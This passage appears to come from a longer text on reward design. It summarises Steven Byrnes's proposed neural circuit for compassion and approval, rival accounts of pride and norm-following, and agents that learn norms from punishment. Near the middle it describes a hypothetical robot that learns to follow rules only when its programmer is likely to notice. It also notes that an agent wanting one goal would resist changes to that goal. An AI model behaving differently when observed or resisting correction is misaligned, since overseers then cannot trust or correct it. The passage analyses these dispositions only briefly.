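The reward terms described so far could use another agent's apples or energy, either taken directly from the simulator or inferred from an expression that followed a fixed rule. A human brain has no such number for another person's state. Genes can wire up a crude face detector, but knowing that a friend is sad depends on concepts that each person has to learn. Steven Byrnes tries to address this problem by proposing a small brain circuit, which he credits with much of human compassion and norm-following.

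### Why genes can't simply reward a friend's happiness

Suppose Rita makes a remark about politics which implies that she thinks you are stupid. It stings only because you know who Rita is, how grammar works and what people can imply without saying. Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025) uses this example to examine how such a remark could trigger an inborn reaction. If the cortex learns from scratch, it ends up with a huge store of unlabelled patterns, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent Rita or an insult. Learning alone can't explain how these patterns become connected to the reaction, because a learning algorithm needs a corrective signal, which something has to generate.

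This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, which is how to connect symbols to what they mean. The connection has to be quite specific. For example, hearing that one acquaintance finds you attractive can feel very different from hearing that another does, though the brain builds both thoughts from the same kinds of data.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, extends the argument to many human values in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), which credits Byrnes's statement of the problem. An engineer can't easily scan a trained neural network and find its concept of a tree. Turner argues that the genome has much the same difficulty with a brain, so it can't make people afraid of death by detecting thoughts about death, and it can't produce many other values this way either. One possible reply is that genes could store something like a few compressed pictures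 of trees and, once the brain has matured, connect to whichever neurons respond to them most. That might work for trees, but it is harder to see what picture could be stored for "my friend is sad".

### From a face detector to another person's feelings

The circuit Byrnes proposes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) begins with detectors that need no learning. The human brainstem probably responds to faces, voices and the way people walk, as a mouse's does to the sight and smell of other mice. Byrnes is confident that such detectors exist because nearly all animals have inborn behaviors directed only at their own species, such as mating, parenting and huddling. The detectors respond to simple patterns of shape and movement, so they make mistakes. He proposes that they all switch on a single signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific"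 flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species).

Byrnes adds short-term predictors so that the flag can come on even when no one else is in the room. These are small learning systems found mostly in and around the amygdala and striatum. Each one takes the cortex's current thought as input and predicts a particular brainstem signal, and the actual signal then corrects the prediction. After enough meetings with Zoe, the predictor for the person flag will respond to her name or to a memory of her. The brainstem can act on that prediction as if the detector itself had fired, so thinking of Zoe is enough to switch on the flag.

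The same mechanism makes a hidden spider frightening and allows people to be rewarded merely for thinking. *Social drives 1* gives the example of a confusing remark from someone important. An hour later you realise it was a compliment, and the reward arrives then, although nothing outside your head has changed.

A predictor learns from whatever thought is active when the correction arrives, and this may be the wrong one. Byrnes imagines someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider scuttles past. Without a safeguard, the predictor would learn to link fear with Taylor Swift. He suggests that the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider, which pushes out the daydream, and by letting the predictor learn only while attention is on what the eyes see. During daydreams and memories, the predictor still gives an output, but its learning rate is zero.

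The last ingredient applies the same two controls to feelings. Byrnes proposes that when the person flag comes on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. Normally a person's concepts of feelings, such as tension or delight, have to match signals from the body. Without that constraint, they fit the rest of the current thought, which is about Zoe. If she looks stressed, the concept of stress becomes active. One of the predictors has learned only from the person's own body, where the concept of stress goes with being stressed. It now outputs "stress", and because the person flag is on, the brainstem can treat the stress as Zoe's.

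The brainstem also needs a signal for how Zoe affects you. If she is a tyrannical boss, a second predictor, which takes visual input, will have learned to predict stress for you when she arrives. Its output can differ from the first predictor's, because Zoe may be relaxed while you are not. The brainstem receives both signals at once.

Controlling the learning rate also answers Byrnes's own objection that ordinary learning would soon remove any pleasure in watching Ahmed eat. If the learning rate is zero whenever the brain is reading someone else's feelings, the predicted reward never drops. Byrnes keeps the overlap between self and other that Beren Millidge relies on, and adds a way to stop learning from removing it.

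*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* calls this brief reading a transient empathetic simulation. When you see a man punched in the stomach, you may cringe before you consider how he feels. Ordinary empathy is slower, often takes effort, and makes the observer's feelings match the other person's. The transient kind only supplies information, and the brain can respond to it with pleasure as easily as with distress.

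Inborn social reactions can therefore respond directly only to what others seem to feel, not to what they see or think. You can work out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but your brainstem has no signal for saxophones like the ones it has for pain and arousal.

### The circuit in eight lines

Byrnes presents the circuit as diagrams. Written as pseudocode, it comes to roughly this:

```
person = person_detector(senses) or person_predictor(thought)
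if person:
    stop attending to own body for a moment
    set learning rate of feeling_predictor to 0
    their_feeling = feeling_predictor(thought)  # below 0: displeased; above 0: pleased
    side = friend_or_enemy(thought)             # below 0: enemy; above 0: friend
    stakes = jump_in_own_arousal                # 0 or more
    reward = side * stakes * their_feeling
```

Suppose a message arrives saying that Maya has failed her driving test. There is no face or voice to detect, but the predictor recognises a thought about a person and switches on the flag. The feeling that fits the rest of the thought is disappointment, say −0.6. What happens next depends on who Maya is. With made-up values for the other terms:

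| Maya is | Her feeling | Side | Stakes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close friend | −0.6 | +0.5 | 2 | −0.6 |
| A friendly acquaintance | −0.6 | +0.5 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| A hated rival | −0.6 | −0.5 | 2 | +0.6 |

A close friend's bad news is unpleasant. If you imagine phoning her and raising her mood to +0.2, the reward for that thought is also +0.2, so calling seems like a good idea. The calculation for a rival differs only in the sign of one term, which makes the rival's bad news pleasant.

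Byrnes included arousal, the body's state of alertness, because people can feel equally friendly toward a neighbour and a boss yet react much more strongly to the boss's moods. Arousal can jump within half a second of recognising someone. He doubts that the brain simply multiplies the terms, since very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

`friend_or_enemy` is the least specified part. Byrnes leaves most of the calculation to other social instincts, though he suggests that it shifts toward "friend" for a person if thoughts of them coincide with good things, such as being given food when hungry. He expects to find two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do.

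A reader of *Social drives 1* listed cases that seem not to fit its account, including envy of a friend who wins an award, admiration for a rival and compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. Byrnes answers that the friend-or-enemy parameter depends on which aspect of a person one is attending to. When someone calls Genghis Khan's killings catastrophic but concedes that he was a talented leader, the parameter switches from enemy to friend mid-sentence. Byrnes no longer thinks envy is a social instinct. A child watching Sally drink juice feels the same frustration as if the juice had run out everywhere, and may start to treat Sally as an enemy for causing it.

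These answers are plausible, but a parameter that can flip within a second or two, depending on private thoughts, will fit almost any reaction after the fact. The reader can't tell whether the explanations came from one consistent model or were made up as needed. Byrnes says he is acutely aware of that risk and calls much of his reply low-confidence brainstorming.

The friend-or-enemy parameter also affects how compact the reward is. The final line multiplies three numbers and is about as short as the coin game's formula. But the eight lines also depend on inborn detectors, two trained predictors, a way of controlling attention and a function that Byrnes hasn't written. By the standard used for the other reward functions, a designer who copied the circuit would have to supply all of these.

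### Why the same circuit would make being liked rewarding

Nothing in the pseudocode refers to oneself, yet Byrnes argues that the circuit also produces a drive to feel liked and admired. The circuit fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact with you, which humans probably have an inborn detector for. If Zoe meets your eye, she is almost certainly thinking about you, whereas someone you overhear or see walking past may not know that you exist. Her feelings therefore tend to be about you when you are most sensitive to them.

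Suppose the circuit gives you ten strong rewards for Zoe's pleasure, and in nine of those cases she has just turned to you and smiled at something you said. The thought "Zoe is pleased with me" was active just before most of the strong rewards. The thought "Zoe is pleased" was active then too, but it was also active on many occasions when she was happy about something else and the reward was weak. Ordinary learning will make the more specific thought, "Zoe is pleased with me", more attractive.

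Eye contact is only one such moment. Someone turning to face you has a similar effect, even if they are wearing sunglasses, and so does someone walking up and saying "hey". Byrnes thinks the ability to detect when another animal is paying attention to you has a long evolutionary history, since a mouse should stop hiding and run once a fox notices it.

The argument depends on what people usually feel when they look at someone. A friend who runs up to tell you about her new job is looking at you, but she is delighted about the job. If most eye contact were like that, a person with this circuit would learn a general liking for other people's good moods. Byrnes gives no figures for how often attention and approval coincide, and such figures would be hard to collect.

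Byrnes traces both compassion and the wish to be liked to one circuit, but he thinks they vary fairly independently between people because the balance depends on when the circuit fires. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact should end up with a strong wish to be liked and weaker compassion. He suggests the reverse for many autistic people, who may respond readily to people at the edge of their attention but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. He also predicts that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

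The arousal term determines whose approval matters. Byrnes now thinks that people care more about someone's approval when the stakes feel higher, provided that the other person isn't an enemy. For example, his nine-year-old works tirelessly to impress his parents, but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him. Byrnes used to think that people want to be liked by those they like.

### Four reward streams from one circuit

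*Social drives 1* divides the circuit's output according to whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you at the time.

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: I want them to like and admire me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer and not to be happy | Provocation Reward: I want to pick fights with them |

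The four names describe clusters of situations, and all four come from the same eight lines. Byrnes expects that a list of everything that set off the circuit in a person's life would fall loosely into these groups. He explains helping, pride and norm-following mostly through Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

He doesn't claim the circuit explains all social behavior. He thinks play, love, lust and loneliness have their own circuits, and that people probably also have a drive to feel feared. That drive could use nearly the same design, replacing the signal that someone seems pleased with one that they seem frightened or submissive. He notes that it might misfire if a bully were threatening both you and a friend, because your friend's submission would then be rewarding. Switching the circuit off whenever you were frightened yourself would fix this, but it would add another condition to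 the design.

### Evidence from animals and the brain

Rats sometimes help each other in flexible ways. Byrnes cites a 2015 experiment by Márquez and colleagues in which rats helped other rats by choosing one arm of a T-shaped maze. In 2014, Bartal and colleagues found that rats would release a trapped rat, but only when they felt friendly toward it, according to Byrnes's summary. A friend-or-enemy parameter would predict that condition.

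Byrnes acknowledges that neither experiment shows that rats respond to another rat's inferred feelings. A happy rat might make a particular squeak that other rats instinctively find rewarding. The rule would then be much simpler than his, because a sound detector would replace the last two ingredients. He also found no evidence for or against rats going out of their way to harm rats they dislike, so rodents may have only the compassionate half of the circuit, or something else entirely.

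Studies of the hypothalamus support the more general claim that small groups of cells there can produce a drive. When an animal is undernourished, one group produces hunger, makes food rewarding, and lowers fertility and sensitivity to pain. Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothalamic circuit for what they call social homeostasis, which Byrnes connects with loneliness. This finding makes it more plausible that the hypothalamus produces social drives, but an animal could seek company whenever it was lonely and still be indifferent to its companions' pain. Byrnes attributes loneliness to a separate circuit.

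Nobody has yet identified the neurons that the compassion circuit requires. Byrnes guesses that the person flag is in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus, and that the friend-or-enemy neurons are somewhere in the medial hypothalamus. Neuroscientists already know of a likely controller for arousal, the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons whose activity changes quickly enough for the role. The failure to find the other neurons isn't strong evidence against the proposal, because the hypothalamus is small, deep and hard to image in humans, and it contains many small groups of cells that nobody has studied closely. One way to look for the person flag would be to find the brainstem's face detector and test each area it sends signals to. A complete wiring map of a mouse brain, which Byrnes expects within years, would also help.

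Some of his evidence is introspective. People feel proud of impressing a friend, especially when they imagine the friend being impressed. He also argues by elimination, since he can't think of another way to build most social instincts if the cortex learns from scratch. The strength of that argument depends on how thoroughly he has considered the alternatives.

Byrnes says he becomes less confident as his argument proceeds. He calls the background, the inborn detectors and the predictors "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about attention control and reading another's feelings, which were newer ideas. He describes the compassion circuit itself as speculative and "oversimplified at best". This is a problem for anyone hoping to copy the circuit, because the parts he is surest of aren't specific to compassion and are also involved in a fear of spiders.

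### Could simpler rewards and learning be enough?

Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, also starts from simple rewards and a brain that learns its own concepts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes human values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that experience has reinforced and that particular contexts activate. For example, seeing a friend smile triggers reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Over many such events, the person acquires something like a friendship shard, which affects decisions when friends are involved.

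The strongest case for doing without Byrnes's circuit builds on this. Children depend on other people for food, warmth and comfort, so many of the thoughts that these rewards strengthen are about others being happy and well disposed. As a child learns that smiles, laughter and good news go together, it comes to value a friend's happiness rather than the smile itself. Adults still need other people, so experience keeps confirming what they learned. This account needs no person flag and no special control of attention or learning rates, and it doesn't depend on neurons that nobody has found. It also fits how people nearly everywhere come to care about family and friends, and often about dogs, though their genes can use only crude sensory cues.

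Pope and Turner could still accept Byrnes's circuit, because their theory is mainly about how rewards turn into values and is compatible with many different rewards. CHAI's example doesn't explain why a smile is rewarding. If the brain has an inborn smile detector connected to reward, it has a social drive, though a much simpler one than Byrnes proposes. Byrnes's proposal conflicts instead with the stronger claim that rewards with no social content are enough.

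Some people hold nearly that view. One defender of empowerment, the drive for control over the future, told Byrnes that this drive fully explains why people pursue status, since status gives them more control. But he acknowledged that altruism and empathy obviously have some inborn basis.

Byrnes's main reply is that care which depends on benefits should fade when the benefits stop. He adds that people want approval even when it is no use to them. For example, he would be much happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his career. A defender of simple rewards could answer that the approval of famous people has usually been useful, and that Byrnes is overgeneralising from this. Byrnes also points out that the wish to be liked varies widely between people and seems almost absent in some psychopaths,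 as one might expect of an inborn drive. This variation is harder to explain if any child would learn the wish from depending on adults, although differences in arousal or in learning itself might also produce it.

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, raises a different challenge. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, she disputes the leading theory that humans inherit mental mechanisms specialised for processing rules, and proposes a cultural explanation instead. Her argument is about norms rather than compassion, and its challenge to Byrnes is limited because his circuit contains nothing about rules. A culture could teach all the rules while an inborn wish for approval made people want to follow them. But if Heyes is right, evidence that people everywhere follow norms is weak support for any particular inborn circuit.

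Byrnes doubts that psychology experiments could settle much. If people with stage fright looked at the audience's eyes more than others did, he could say that eye contact causes the fright, and if they looked less, he could say that they were avoiding eye contact. A better test would involve a concern that never benefits the person who has it.

A thought experiment can distinguish the two theories. A rat has learned that a certain chamber gives shocks, and it repeatedly sees a familiar companion go in. No sound or smell gets out, and the companion's fate never affects the rat's own food, warmth or company. Under both theories, the rat may be distressed at first, because the scene resembles its own bad experience. If the rat learns only from non-social rewards, the distress should fade over many trials, as a prediction does when the predicted event never follows. In Byrnes's circuit, the thought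 of the companion's pain triggers real punishment every time, so the distress should last and the rat should keep trying to open the chamber. Blocking squeaks and smells also rules out the simpler explanation of the rat experiments.

Recordings from the hypothalamus could then show whether some group of neurons responds each time to the companion's supposed pain. Silencing those neurons should gradually end the rat's efforts to help without affecting its interest in food. If the distress did fade, the result would be less clear, because rats may not be able to infer pain they can't see or hear. Researchers would then have to repeat the test in monkeys or people, whose hypothalamus is harder to study.

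## How sympathy and approval could lead to helping, pride and norm-following

Suppose Byrnes is right that people get Sympathy Reward when a friend seems happy and Approval Reward when a friend seems pleased with them. Whether these rewards make a learner kind or honest depends on what it comes to want after years of receiving them, and some of those wants are unkind.

### Relieving suffering or looking away

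Sympathy Reward most obviously produces a wish to help. A friend's distress is unpleasant, so ending it is a relief. *Social drives 1* extends this to moral principles. The idea that we should prevent suffering seems appealing when someone considers it, and Byrnes attributes much of that appeal to Sympathy Reward.

But the reward responds to the thought of a friend's suffering, so thinking about something else brings relief too. With the made-up values used earlier for Maya, who failed her driving test, a close friend's reward for thinking about her was −0.6, and a phone call that cheered her up would change it to +0.2. Suppose the call also takes effort worth 0.3:

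| Response | Sympathy Reward | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell on it and do nothing | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Phone her | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Think about something else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Looking away scores higher than calling, and the gap is wider if Maya's mother has died and a call can only raise Maya's mood from −0.9 to −0.5, because calling then scores −0.8. Byrnes makes a similar point about litter in a park. People might pick up one piece, but if someone has emptied a whole dumpster on the grass, they sit somewhere else.

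Byrnes tries to explain why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxiety can hold a person's attention against their will, and that love and a general interest in other people also help. Approval Reward is another part of his explanation, because it is pleasant to imagine others admiring one's compassion. If that pleasure adds 0.2 to the first phone call, the total becomes +0.1 and the person calls. He also uses Approval Reward to explain why people often feel better after helping than they did before they knew about the problem.

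He lists five ways in which sympathy fails, and each corresponds to a different part of the circuit:

| Failure | Effect on the circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | No thought about the person arises | A commuter looking at her phone doesn't notice a man crying |
| Not seeing a person | The person flag stays off | A visitor stares at a patient's deformity and not at his face |
| Seeing an enemy | The friend-or-enemy term turns negative | A fan enjoys a rival player's injury |
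| Seeing someone unimportant | Arousal hardly rises | A manager barely reacts to a cleaner's bad news |
| Believing the person is fine | The predicted feeling is wrong | A farmer assumes that his exhausted labourers are content |

All of these can be honest mistakes, but each also spares people an unpleasant feeling, which gives them a motive to make it. A slave owner who persuaded himself that his slaves were content would have felt better than one who noticed their misery. Sympathy can also extend too far, for example to teddy bears, though Byrnes thinks people have much less incentive to make that mistake.

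Even when sympathy works, it responds to how people feel rather than what they want. It gives someone a reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to interrupt a struggle that the friend finds meaningful. Approval Reward discourages this, since the friend would be furious to find out, and Byrnes thinks it usually outweighs sympathy. People also tend to assume that others enjoy what they enjoy. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs him to watch a video-game victory and thanks him with delight afterward, despite hearing plainly that Byrnes doesn't care.

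### From praise to pride

Approval Reward first arises from interactions with real people. For example, a teenager named Dan returns a lost wallet and tells his friends, who are impressed. The thought "they're pleased with me" is active just before the reward, so Dan comes to want credit and to avoid blame. These desires often make people helpful, but they also lead people to flatter their bosses and hide their mistakes. At this stage, Dan wants to look honest but has no reason to act honestly when nobody is watching.

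The next step relies on the learned predictors that let a thought trigger real reward. Dan can imagine his friends hearing about the wallet before he tells them. This is much less rewarding than their actual praise, but it is immediate and takes almost no effort, so he does it often. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people did it 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. When someone important compliments one of his own blog posts, Byrnes feels a strong urge to reread it, and he thinks that while rereading he imagines that person enjoying each paragraph.

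Dan also starts to think of himself as honest. To do that, he has to picture himself partly from the outside, and Byrnes argues that such thoughts are closely associated with how one looks to other people. The thought "I'm honest" therefore brings some of the reward of being admired, even if Dan has no particular friend in mind. Byrnes calls this self-administered approval pride.

Later, Dan finds another wallet on an empty street. He feels ashamed at the thought of keeping it and proud at the thought of returning it. After many such occasions, the thought of honesty has come just before reward often enough that Dan desires honesty itself, and he returns a wallet without thinking about his friends. In this sense he follows the norm for its own sake, although pride, a reward that comes from an imagined audience, still maintains the desire.

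Byrnes thinks approval has some influence even when a person is sure that nobody will find out, though it may be very small. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider can't escape doesn't make the anxiety go away. A reader objected that guilt over a secret wrong looks more like a direct penalty for breaking a norm, with no audience involved. Byrnes answered that a person can consciously believe "nobody will ever know" and still react viscerally to the thought of being found out. He also suggested that guilty people sometimes punish themselves because they have learned that suffering can help repair a friendship, since victims tend to stop being angry once the offender has suffered enough.

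Researchers could distinguish the two views by tracking people who stop admiring the group that taught them a norm. If guilt depends on an imagined audience, it should fade as they come to admire different people. A direct penalty for breaking the norm should last longer.

Byrnes's account predicts whose norms people adopt. They care most about the approval of friends and people they look up to, so 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore or flout the norms of 40-year-olds. He thinks most self-described rebels are also following someone else's norms, perhaps those of a film character.

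### Wants about wants

People can want sweets and wish they didn't. Byrnes (2025) claims in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that such desires about one's own desires come mostly from Approval Reward.

Desires about one's own desires could also arise by ordinary planning. Wanting something mainly makes an agent more likely to get it, so an agent that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep wanting to. An agent that relied only on this reasoning would endorse whatever it already wanted. It might be torn between two goals, but it wouldn't regard one as its true self and the other as a shameful urge.

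Approval Reward adds another route because it can respond to a person's thoughts, which other people can't read. The thought "I'm someone who loves long walks" can be rewarding whether or not it leads to a walk. According to Byrnes, the desires that people endorse are therefore roughly the ones that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read minds.

He gives the example of someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire the outdoors and find books embarrassing, the person will probably say they skipped their walk because they're addicted to a stupid book. Among bookish friends, the same person would blame restlessness for keeping them from reading. The two desires are the same in both cases, but the person identifies with a different one and will use willpower to support it.

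This would also explain why people are fairly relaxed about their goals changing as they grow older. An agent that wants only to cure cancer should resist any change to that goal, but people who want approval have no particular reason to keep their present desires if their friends would admire new ones.

Byrnes is right to say "mostly", because a smoker may wish she didn't want cigarettes simply because she fears lung cancer, which is ordinary planning. His evidence that approval is the larger source is largely introspective. One commenter reports replacing the imagined judge with a fictional character they chose, and says they soon felt proud of selfish acts and were hardly affected by the deaths of loved ones. This is one person's unverified account, but it is what the theory would predict, and it suggests that people can tamper with the imagined judge.

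Byrnes contrasts Dan with a robot whose programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following a rule. He thinks the robot would learn to want to be noticed following rules, rather than become proud of following them. Suppose the effort of following a rule reduces reward by 0.1 and the button adds 1. The robot gains 0.9 when the programmer notices and loses 0.1 when she doesn't, so it should learn to obey only when she is likely to notice. If Dan's effort also reduces his reward by 0.1 but imagined approval adds 0.2, he still gains 0.1 on an empty street.

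The robot's reward is behaviour-based, meaning it depends only on outward actions and their effects, while Dan's also depends on what he is thinking. The argument assumes that the robot can tell when the programmer is likely to notice. If it had no way to tell, it would do best to always obey, provided she noticed more than one time in ten. A capable robot would probably find clues to when she is likely to notice.

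### Who throws the first stone?

Byrnes at first explained norm enforcement the same way as norm-following. If Dan's friends admire honesty, he wants them to associate him with it. He can create that association by being honest in front of them or by criticising a liar.

A reader pointed out a gap. Criticising a liar impresses Dan's friends only if they already take punishment as a sign of what the punisher values. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, it would earn no approval, so nobody would have that reason to start, and nobody would see any examples to learn from. Let $c$ be the cost of punishing someone, $A$ the approval that an onlooker gives to people who share the norm, and $q$ the probability that the onlooker reads the punishment in this way. Approval alone motivates punishment only if

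$$qA > c$$

If punishing loses 1 unit of reward and approval is worth 4, $q$ has to be above a quarter for punishing to be worthwhile. $q$ is about zero in the group with no history of punishment, so approval can sustain punishment but can't start it. Sympathy for victims could explain the first punishments of harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

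Byrnes replied with a two-step account. The first step is a conflict that doesn't involve norms. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse by arguing for sushi, so Alice's brain moves Beth toward "enemy". Alice gets angry, and hurting Beth becomes rewarding, even without an audience.

Everyone sees many such quarrels and learns that an angry person usually thinks the target of their anger is doing something bad. That raises $q$. Now suppose Carol admires Doris, and Doris loves baggy jeans. If Carol mocks Ella for wearing skinny ones, Doris will infer that Carol feels strongly about baggy jeans, and Carol expects Doris to approve. Carol may make herself really angry, or she may only act angry.

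The reader found this plausible, provided that Byrnes can explain how the friend-or-enemy parameter gets updated. A drawback of the reply is that it makes norm enforcement depend on hostility as well as on the wish for approval. An agent with only the friendly half of the circuit could still learn to punish rule-breakers from people who already do. But a group of only such agents might never start punishing rule-breakers, unless they worked out that punishment protects victims.

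### Pride as a forecast of others' esteem

Sznycer, Al-Shawaf and colleagues, psychologists with a very different view of the brain, have also connected pride to approval. Their 2017 paper, *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride*, tested the idea that pride is an internal forecast of how much an act would raise a person's value in the eyes of others. A hunter deciding whether to chase a difficult animal would weigh the effort against both the meat and the esteem he expected from his band. He would miss chances to become valued if his forecast was too low, and waste effort on feats that impressed nobody if it was too high.

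People in 16 countries read short descriptions of acts and traits, such as being generous. One group rated how positively they would view someone who fitted each description, and a separate group rated how proud they would be if it fitted them. In every country, the acts and traits that the first group viewed most positively were also the ones that the second group said would make them proudest.

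These countries share a lot of media, so Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018), in *Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies*, repeated the test with 567 adults in ten small communities. The communities included semi-nomadic herders in Tuva, Russia; subsistence farmers in Morocco; and people who forage and garden on a small scale in Nicaragua's Bosawás Reserve. Participants rated ten scenarios on a four-point scale. On average, pride correlated at 0.66 with the valuations of people in the same community and at 0.29 with the valuations of people in other communities. Some samples were small, with only 29 people in Tuva across both conditions, so the averages are more informative than any one community's result.

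Cohen, Chun and Sznycer (2020), in *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?*, replicated the pride study with 81 students in Hawaii and found a correlation of 0.90 between valuation and pride across 25 scenarios. Being trustworthy scored highest on both, at 6.74 out of 7 for valuation and 6.15 for pride. Knocking out an opponent in a public fight scored 3.14 for valuation and 3.77 for pride. The lead author of the original studies helped with the replication, but the other two researchers collected and analysed the data. The 2020 paper also replicated an earlier result for shame. Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*, extended the shame work to 15 small-scale societies.

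*Pride*, a web page by the Center for Evolutionary Psychology, describes a test of whether the match between pride and others' valuations reflected good feelings in general. Separate groups in India and the United States rated pride, happiness, excitement and amusement. Happiness also correlated with others' valuations, but when the researchers analysed all four emotions together, only pride independently predicted those valuations in both countries. In a further test, they added scenarios that Indians and Americans judged differently, and on these pride no longer matched the foreign audience's ratings.

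These findings fit Byrnes's account, although Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who co-authored the original studies, would probably disagree with him about learning from scratch. But the findings don't show that pride is about other people's approval. The people who rated their own pride came from the same communities as the people who rated others. If everyone felt proud of living up to their own standards, and neighbours shared most of those standards, the correlations would look much the same. A stronger test would check whether the pride of people who privately disagree with their neighbours follows their own values or the ones they know to be popular.

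The ratings are also of imagined situations, so they measure what people expect to feel, not what they do. They don't indicate whether pride comes from a specialised evolved system, as these researchers believe, or from a simple reward and a lot of learning.

### Obligation without admiration

The psychologists Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) think that reputation explains only part of why people conform. Their theoretical paper, *The sense of should*, distinguishes three motives. A person may want praise, may feel obliged to do what others expect, or may act on a personal value that others don't share. They call the feeling of obligation the sense of should. It keeps people in their seats when they need the toilet during a lecture, even though staying is unlikely to earn them admiration.

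The human brain accounts for about 20% of the body's energy use, and in their model the brain uses energy to process events it failed to predict. Doing what others expect keeps their behavior predictable, whereas someone who stands up and sings in the middle of a lecture can no longer predict how the audience will react. People learn to feel anxious before they violate an expectation, and this anxiety leads them to conform. The model has no drive for approval and no circuit dedicated to social life.

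Theriault and colleagues quote Adam Smith, who thought that people want to be approved of and also to be "what ought to be approved of". Smith argued that if people had only the first desire, they would care only about appearing fit for society. Byrnes would explain both desires with one reward, which responds to real praise in the first case and imagined praise in the second. Theriault and colleagues attribute the feeling of obligation to a separate source.

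The two accounts imply different reactions when a person could pleasantly surprise others. Suppose a man whose friends all know he is stingy considers paying for everyone's dinner. On Byrnes's account, he should find the idea attractive because his friends would be delighted. On the other account, it should make him uneasy because he would be violating their expectations and couldn't predict their reaction. Many people would probably feel some of both, in which case approval isn't the only source of norm-following.

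In their comment *The epistemic value of conformity*, Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021) describe the sense of should as intrinsically fragile. One difficulty is that if people conform only to make their surroundings predictable, any easier way of doing this, such as staying at home, should work as well. A wish for approval doesn't have this problem, because a person who stays at home gets no praise.

### Why a drive and not a calculation

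Evolution seems to have given most people Approval Reward, and Byrnes's explanation is that people are poor planners, especially when young. A perfectly rational planner wouldn't need the drive, because it could work out when a good reputation would be useful and behave well on those occasions. But a child who had to calculate the long-term benefits of being liked would often fail to think of them, or wouldn't bother. Children who simply want to be liked make friends, though they sometimes seek approval that has no use. Pain is similar in that people who can't feel it, because of leprosy or an inborn condition, are often careless about injuries even though they know the consequences.

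The drive also makes long plans easier to carry out. Byrnes thinks someone who saves for three months to buy a car is usually rewarded while saving, as well as when they get the car, because they feel proud of saving and tell their friends about it.

A drive for approval could evolve more easily than the plain concern for others that selection removed from the Cleanup agents when they met at random. People who seek approval by helping benefit if their neighbours remember who helped and look after those people when they are ill. But the argument from poor planning gives no reason to expect this drive in an agent that plans well. Whether pride would survive in someone with great power is a separate question.

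### When the norm is harmful

Approval Reward does not determine which norms people follow. Byrnes says that norm-following can mean being honest or ruthless, depending on whom a person admires, and that some people take pride in viciousness. In *Two neurocomputational building blocks of social norm compliance*, Colombo (2013) reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of how brains learn norms. If evolution shaped the learning system and not what it learns, people can acquire norms that are irrational or even immoral. The "sense of should" has the same weakness, since others may expect a person to hurt someone. Theriault-Brown accepts in a later article, *Our brains use morality to save energy*, that these pressures can motivate violence as well as bravery.

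Byrnes estimates that about 99% of people have an intrinsic motive to follow and enforce norms, whatever those norms are. He thinks this motive is why most judges and police officers are honest in countries where institutions work well. If the estimate is even roughly right, almost as many people would be willing to enforce a cruel norm as a good one.

Sympathy for the victims partly counteracts a harmful norm, but the norm can also weaken that sympathy. If a group teaches its children that outsiders are enemies, the friend-or-enemy term changes sign and an outsider's pain becomes pleasant to watch. A boy who throws a stone at an outsider is then rewarded by both the outsider's pain and his friends' laughter.

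## Norms learned from punishment and disapproval in simulated groups

Hungry people need food in every society, so a designer could write one reward for feeding them and use it anywhere. A reward for following a particular norm would work only where that norm holds. A penalty for driving on the left would suit France but cause crashes in Britain, and it would have been wrong in Sweden until 1967, when the country changed sides. If the reward function contained the rules, somebody would have to rewrite it for each group and whenever a group changed its rules.

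A designer could instead specify how an agent learns norms and let the group determine which norms it learns. The reward function could penalise the agent for whatever nearby people disapprove of, a short rule that doesn't need to mention specific norms, such as those for driving. Abel and colleagues proved that a single reward function cannot always express a task across several environments, but including the group's reactions in the reward function's input may avoid this problem. The designer must then supply a detector for disapproval and a way for the agent to learn which acts provoke it.

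### A classifier trained on punishments

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, tried this in simulated groups where agents can punish one another with a zapping beam. Each agent has a policy, which chooses its actions, and a separate neural network that classifies other agents' behavior as approved or disapproved. Training works as follows:

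1. Whenever one agent has another in range, the simulator records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. A zap counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval.
2. Every agent receives all of these records, including those of punishments it didn't witness.
3. Each agent trains its own classifier to predict, from the image just before the decision, whether a zap will follow.
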